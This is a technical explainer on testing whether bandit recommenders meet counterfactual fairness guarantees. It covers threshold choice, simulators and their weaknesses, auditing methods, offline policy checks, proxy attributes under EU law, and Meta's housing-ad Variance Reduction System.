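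The effect of a given threshold also depends on the scale of the reward. At $\tau = 0.05$, a lesson that men finish 60% of the time and women 50% of the time fails the constraint, while an advertisement that 4% of men and no women click passes. If typical click rates are around 2%, this threshold almost never has any effect, and a limit on the ratio of the two rates would be more useful.

None of the papers on bandits with this constraint derives $\tau$ from the harm a gap causes. Chen and colleagues call it a predefined threshold, and Huh and colleagues fix its value. The main experiments use values from 0.001 to 0.5. The regret bounds take the threshold as an input, so they don't help in choosing a value. Most of the data are simulated clicks, which don't measure how a missed click affects a person. Mittelstadt and colleagues make the same complaint about fairness research in general. In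 their example of facial recognition, a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest if the police use the system, while a missed match can lead to deportation if the state uses it to monitor visa conditions.

A designer could set the threshold from a harm that people can judge. Suppose the training platform makes 40 recommendations a year to each user, and the people affected agree that ethnicity should never reduce anyone's completed courses by more than two a year. If every gap could run in the same direction, the threshold would have to be $2/40 = 0.05$. The users have to choose the limit of two courses, and it would be different for loans or medical calls.

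## Testing whether a recommender meets its fairness guarantee

A platform can compare its prediction with whether a woman clicked an engineering advertisement, but it cannot observe whether she would have clicked it as a man. Randomised experiments don't help, because the platform can randomise which items users see but not their gender. It therefore has to infer reward-based violations from other users' responses and a causal model.

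Item-based violations are easier to test for, because the platform can run its policy on any profile. The only remaining uncertainty is what profile the user would have had.

### Simulators in which the truth is known

Researchers avoid the problem by simulating users. They write the reward equations themselves, so they know the expected reward of every item under both values of the protected attribute and can count violations exactly. These are the simulators behind the main bandit papers:

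| Simulator | Items | Simulated reward | Rounds | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, email | 36 | One twelfth of the sum of template, fitness, subject length and send time, plus noise | 5,000 | 5 |
| Huang and colleagues, Adult-Video | 16 | One fifth of the sum of age, income, ratings and views, plus noise | 5,000 | 5 |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | 20 | 1 if a score plus normally distributed noise passes a cut-off, otherwise 0 | up to 10,000 | not given with the results |
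| Huh and colleagues, causal model | 20 | Click with a logistic probability | 10,000 | 10 |
| Huh and colleagues, random features | 5 | Click with a logistic probability | 10,000 | 10 |

The true gaps in these simulators are often tiny or artificial. In the 20-item simulator of Huh and colleagues, a user has a confounder $W$ and a mediator $M$, and each item has a number $D$. Before the simulator clips extreme values, the weighted sum behind the click probability is

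$$\frac{MD}{3} - \frac{W}{5}.$$

The protected attribute affects clicks only by changing the spread of the mediator $M$. For one typical user, switching the attribute moves $M$ from 0.82 to 0.76, which gives an item with $D = 1$ a gap of about 0.004. This is why the paper needs thresholds as strict as 0.001. Because the attribute acts only through $M$, a test that switches the attribute but keeps $M$ fixed, as in Chen and colleagues' definition, would find a gap of exactly zero for every item.

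The five-item simulator has no causal model. One item is fair by construction, and each of the other four gets a counterfactual profile at random. Those four items have gaps of at most about 0.12, and the threshold is 0.05, so a single choice can exceed the threshold by at most about 0.07.

A high-probability guarantee applies to a whole run, so testing it takes many runs. If the true chance of a violation in a run is 40%, five runs will all be free of violations about 8% of the time, since $0.6^5 \approx 0.08$. It takes 59 runs without a violation to support, at 95% confidence, a claim that at most 5% of runs contain one.

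All five simulators give the algorithm the correct features or the correct causal graph. Chen and colleagues generate clicks with normal noise while their algorithm assumes a logistic curve, but the normal and logistic curves have nearly the same shape, so this is a mild test of how the algorithm performs with a wrong model. No simulator in the table includes returning users, a mislabelled attribute, an attribute with more than two values, or tastes that change over time.

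### What each measure leaves out

The papers count unfair decisions and report positive violation, regret against the fair oracle, and penalised regret, in which an unfair item earns nothing:

$$R^{\text{pen}}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[r(x_t,a_t^*) - r(x_t,a_t)\,\mathbf{1}\{|\Delta(x_t,a_t)| \le \tau\}\Big].$$

Here $a_t^*$ is the best fair item for the user in round $t$, and the indicator is 1 if the chosen item is fair and 0 otherwise.

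Suppose all users are alike, $\tau = 0.2$, and there are four items. F has a reward of 0.6 and a gap of 0.1, U has a reward of 0.7 and a gap of 0.5, N has a reward of 0.65 and a gap of 0.21, and G has a reward of 0.5 and no gap. Four systems run for 10,000 rounds:

| System | Unfair decisions | Positive violation | Regret | Penalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F, but U in 500 rounds | 500 | 150 | $-50$ | 300 |
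| Always N | 10,000 | 100 | $-500$ | 6,000 |
| Always G | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Regret is negative in the second and third rows because U and N earn more than F, so low regret may mean only that a system ignores the constraint.

The other measures give conflicting rankings of the two systems. The system that always shows N makes 20 times as many unfair decisions as the second system but has less positive violation, because N is only just over the threshold. Penalised regret adds 0.6 each time N or U is shown, even though U's gap is far larger. By this measure the second system also does better than the system that always shows G, even though that system never treats anyone unfairly.

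Penalised regret also depends on the reward of the best fair item. If that reward were 0.05, an unfair choice with a gap of 0.5 would add only 0.05 to the total. A platform with low click rates could therefore make many unfair choices and still have low penalised regret.

The totals don't show who was affected. The violation of 150 in the second row averages 0.015 per round, but if the 500 rounds were all the visits by a group that makes up 5% of users, each member would have been over the threshold by 0.3 on every visit.

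The item-based papers use other measures. Random choice gets a perfect 0 on the unfairness score in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, so the score means little without the reward. Cui and colleagues measure how well a classifier can guess the attribute instead of how often recommendations change, because trying every counterfactual prompt is infeasible. The two measures can give different results, as the job platform's code showed.

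### Auditing a running system

A simulator can expose a faulty algorithm, but a platform also needs to test its live system. The auditor should start by writing down the causal graph, the paths that count as unfair, the choice between the item-based and reward-based definitions, the threshold, and the confidence required. These choices can reverse the result, as they did for the bookkeeping course on the training platform.

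Next, the auditor replays the log. A bandit changes its policy after each response, so the platform has to save either the policy's state or the probability of each item in every round. For each logged user, the auditor changes the protected attribute, recalculates every feature that depends on it, and runs the saved policy on the new profile. Suppose the job platform showed the woman with three past clicks the engineering advertisement with probability 0.1 and the general one with probability 0.9. With the five clicks she would have had as a man, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The difference is half the sum of the absolute changes, $(0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6$.

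Repeating the replay with only the attribute changed helps show how gender affects the recommendations. If this replay gives a difference of zero and the full replay gives 0.6, gender affects them only through the click history.

For reward-based fairness, the auditor estimates each item's reward gap, with an uncertainty interval, using data from users who saw the item. Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* describes an open-source Python library that does much of this calculation. The library splits a difference between groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects. For individuals, it fits equations to the designer's causal graph and simulates each person under both values of the protected attribute. This takes about a second per person with parallel computing, or nearly three hours for 10,000 users.

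An auditor should compare the two methods because they can disagree, as they do in the library's published results. On census data, a model was 20.3 percentage points less likely to predict a high income for women than for men. The library attributed 16.5 points to the direct effect, 3.9 to the indirect effect and none to the spurious effect. The individual method, however, found that changing women's gender moved their predictions by only about 3 points on average. These results are inconsistent because, with no spurious effect, changing women's gender should raise their average prediction to that of men, a change of 20.3 points.

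The law-school example has the same problem. Its graph has no confounders, so the average individual change has to equal the group difference. But White students' predicted grades were 0.978 higher than Black students', while the individual score was 0.001. Mahajan cites this as an example of fairness differing between individuals and groups, which can happen for single individuals but not for their average in this graph. An auditor who sees such a disagreement should look for an error in the fitted model before reporting either number.

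When some users have no counterparts in the other group, the data give only a range. The third of minority users on the training platform who have taken no courses are such a case. Leaving out where people grew up, they finish the bookkeeping course 30% of the time. Their counterfactual rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so their gap lies between $-0.3$ and $0.7$. The other two-thirds have a gap of 0.2. The average gap is therefore between

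$$\tfrac{2}{3}(0.2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-0.3) \approx 0.03 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{2}{3}(0.2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.7) \approx 0.37.$$

At $\tau = 0.25$ the audit should report that it cannot decide. Only extrapolating from the linear equation gives exactly 0.2.

The auditor should then repeat the analysis under other plausible graphs and calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the verdict. Suppose the estimated direct gap is 0.2, and some users have unrecorded bookkeeping experience that raises their chance of finishing by 0.2. If this experience were 25 percentage points more common among minority users than among majority users with the same recorded features, the estimate would understate the gap by $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$, and the true gap would reach the threshold of 0.25. People who know the users can judge whether a difference that large is likely.

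Ordinary logs contain little data on items that the policy rarely shows to some users. The platform can collect the missing data by showing random items in a small share of rounds, which it should pick before seeing who arrives. Estimating one item's average gap to within 0.05, at 95% confidence, takes up to about 1,540 random showings if the two groups are equally common, or about 4,270 if one of them makes up 10% of users. With 20 items and 1.5% of rounds random, the share Spotify uses, this requires about 2 million rounds in the first case and 5.7 million in the second. Separate estimates for different kinds of user need more rounds. Showing random items gives no data on profiles that no real user has, so the range for the training platform would stay as wide.

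A passing result also goes out of date, because the bandit keeps learning and users change. Chen and colleagues leave shifts over time to future work. Testing every week raises the chance of a false pass. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a system whose gap is just over the threshold, and the tests are independent, the system has a 93% chance of passing at least once in 52 weeks. Keeping the yearly risk at 5% means allowing each test a risk of about 0.1%, which takes roughly three and a half times as much data per test.

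### Testing a new policy on old records

*Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier et al., 2019) introduces RobinHood, an algorithm that checks a policy for unfairness before launch. It uses one part of the stored records to pick a promising policy and the rest to calculate a high-probability upper bound on that policy's unfairness. If the bound exceeds the designer's limit, RobinHood returns no policy.

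Suppose the limit on the gap between two groups' average rewards is 0.1, and the candidate's gap in the second part of the data is 0.04. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard 95% bound adds 0.061 if there are 1,000 records per group. The total is 0.101, so RobinHood would reject the policy. With 2,000 records per group, the bound adds 0.043 and the policy passes. These figures assume that the old system chose items as the candidate would. Otherwise the records need reweighting, and the bound adds more.

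When hundreds of candidate recommenders are compared on the same data, some unfair ones will look fair by chance. Testing them on records held out from the comparison is likely to show that they are unfair.

Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, argue that RobinHood's search is hard to scale to large datasets and that its guarantee can make it too cautious and greatly reduce its reward. Their example is a system that chooses when to remind patients to collect prescriptions. Women already collected their prescriptions more often than men, and a policy trained only to raise the collection rate widened the difference.

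Guo and colleagues' method limits the difference between the groups' average rewards. The designer can set the limit at the old policy's difference, so that the new policy doesn't widen the gap. During training, the method multiplies the rewards of the group that is ahead by a number below 1 and those of the other group by a number above 1, for instance 0.7 and 1.3, and adjusts these multipliers until the difference is within the limit. If the multiplier for the group that is ahead fell below zero, harming that group would increase the system's training reward, so they suggest a cap to limit this.

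To estimate each group's reward under the new policy, they use a doubly robust estimator, which corrects a model's prediction with the rewards in the log:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat r(x_i,\pi(x_i)) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid x_i)}\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\right].$$

Here $\hat r$ is the model's prediction, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_b$ is the old one. Suppose the old policy showed the bookkeeping course to half of 1,000 minority users, and 210 of those 500 finished it. The new policy would show it to everyone, and the model wrongly predicts that 50% will finish. Each record with the course gets a weight of $1/0.5 = 2$, so the correction is $2 \times (210 - 250)/1{,}000 = -0.08$. This lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.42, the rate observed among the 500 users who saw the course.

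Guo and colleagues prove that their training procedure converges, but unlike RobinHood's test, this proof does not limit the chance that the final policy is unfair. A platform could train with their method and then run a separate test on records held back from training.

Their measure compares group averages, which don't show much about how the policy treats any one user. RobinHood accepts many definitions of unfairness, so a designer could in principle define it as the counterfactual gap. The guarantee would then account for sampling error but not for a wrong causal graph, because the second half of the records has the same hidden confounders as the first.

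### When the platform does not know the attribute

Many platforms don't record users' ethnicity, and some don't record their gender. Auditors often use a proxy instead, such as an estimate of ethnicity from surname and neighbourhood. If the proxy's errors are unrelated to the reward, they shrink the measured gap. Suppose 85% of the users labelled minority belong to the minority, and 95% of those labelled majority belong to the majority. The measured gap is then $0.85 + 0.95 - 1 = 0.8$ times the true one, so a true gap of 0.12 appears as 0.096 and passes at $\tau = 0.1$. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct this by dividing the measured gap by 0.8.

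The correction fails when the proxy's labelling errors are related to rewards. Suppose there are 9,000 majority users, who finish a course 60% of the time, and 1,000 minority users. Of the minority users, 700 live in mostly minority areas and finish 40% of the time, and 300 live elsewhere and finish 55% of the time. A proxy based on neighbourhood labels those 300 as majority. The true gap in completion rates between the groups is 15.5 percentage points, but the measured gap is 19.8. Estimating gender from clicks carries a similar risk, because it mislabels the men and women whose clicks are least typical of their gender, which exaggerates the difference in tastes.

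Proxies work less well for replaying individual histories. If a proxy misclassifies the woman with three clicks as a man, the job platform infers an interest of 1 instead of 3 and gives her a counterfactual history of one click instead of five. Asking a sample of users to state their gender or ethnicity avoids this error, though people who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

European law restricts both approaches. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other characteristics, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Gender and age are not on this list, but the regulation's ordinary rules still cover them. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the prohibition also covers data that reveal a sensitive characteristic indirectly, so using a proxy does not avoid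 it.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must control and document access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. High-risk systems include those that target job advertisements, so this exception could cover the job platform. A music or news recommender would usually fall outside it and need another legal basis, such as consent. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems, so a platform should check the current text before relying on it.

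### Meta's correction for housing advertisements

Meta's Variance Reduction System is a rare example of a fairness correction in a large live system. Meta built it under a June 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, which had alleged that Meta's advertising tools discriminated in violation of the Fair Housing Act. Meta began using it for housing advertisements in January 2023 and planned to extend it to job and credit advertisements.

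The system compares the people eligible to see an advertisement, given the advertiser's targeting choices and Meta's rules, with the people who have seen it. If the two groups differ in their mix of sexes or estimated ethnicities, the system adjusts the advertisement's bids in later auctions to reduce the difference. Meta estimates ethnicity from surnames and neighbourhoods and adds noise to the group totals for privacy.

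Under Meta's settlement with the Justice Department, the difference between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it was the share of views that would have to go to another group for the two mixes to match. If half of the eligible people are women but women get 42% of the views, the difference is 8%. The targets for the end of 2023 covered advertisements with more than 300 views. The difference by sex had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of them, and the difference by estimated ethnicity had to be at most 10% for 81.0%, so almost one in five could exceed the limit on ethnicity. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked Meta's compliance under court supervision.

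The settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta can now choose whether to keep the system running.

Even if every advertisement met the target exactly, that would not make the system counterfactually fair. Suppose half of the eligible people are women, and the system shows a flat to high-income women and low-income men in equal numbers. The audience matches the target, but a high-income woman who saw the flat would not have seen it had she been a man with the same income. The system also equalises views regardless of whether they lead to a home.

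Its advantage is that an outsider can check it. Guidehouse needed only counts of views and the proxy for ethnicity, not a causal graph or an estimate of what anyone would have done as a member of another group. An auditor of a counterfactual guarantee would also have to defend the causal graph.
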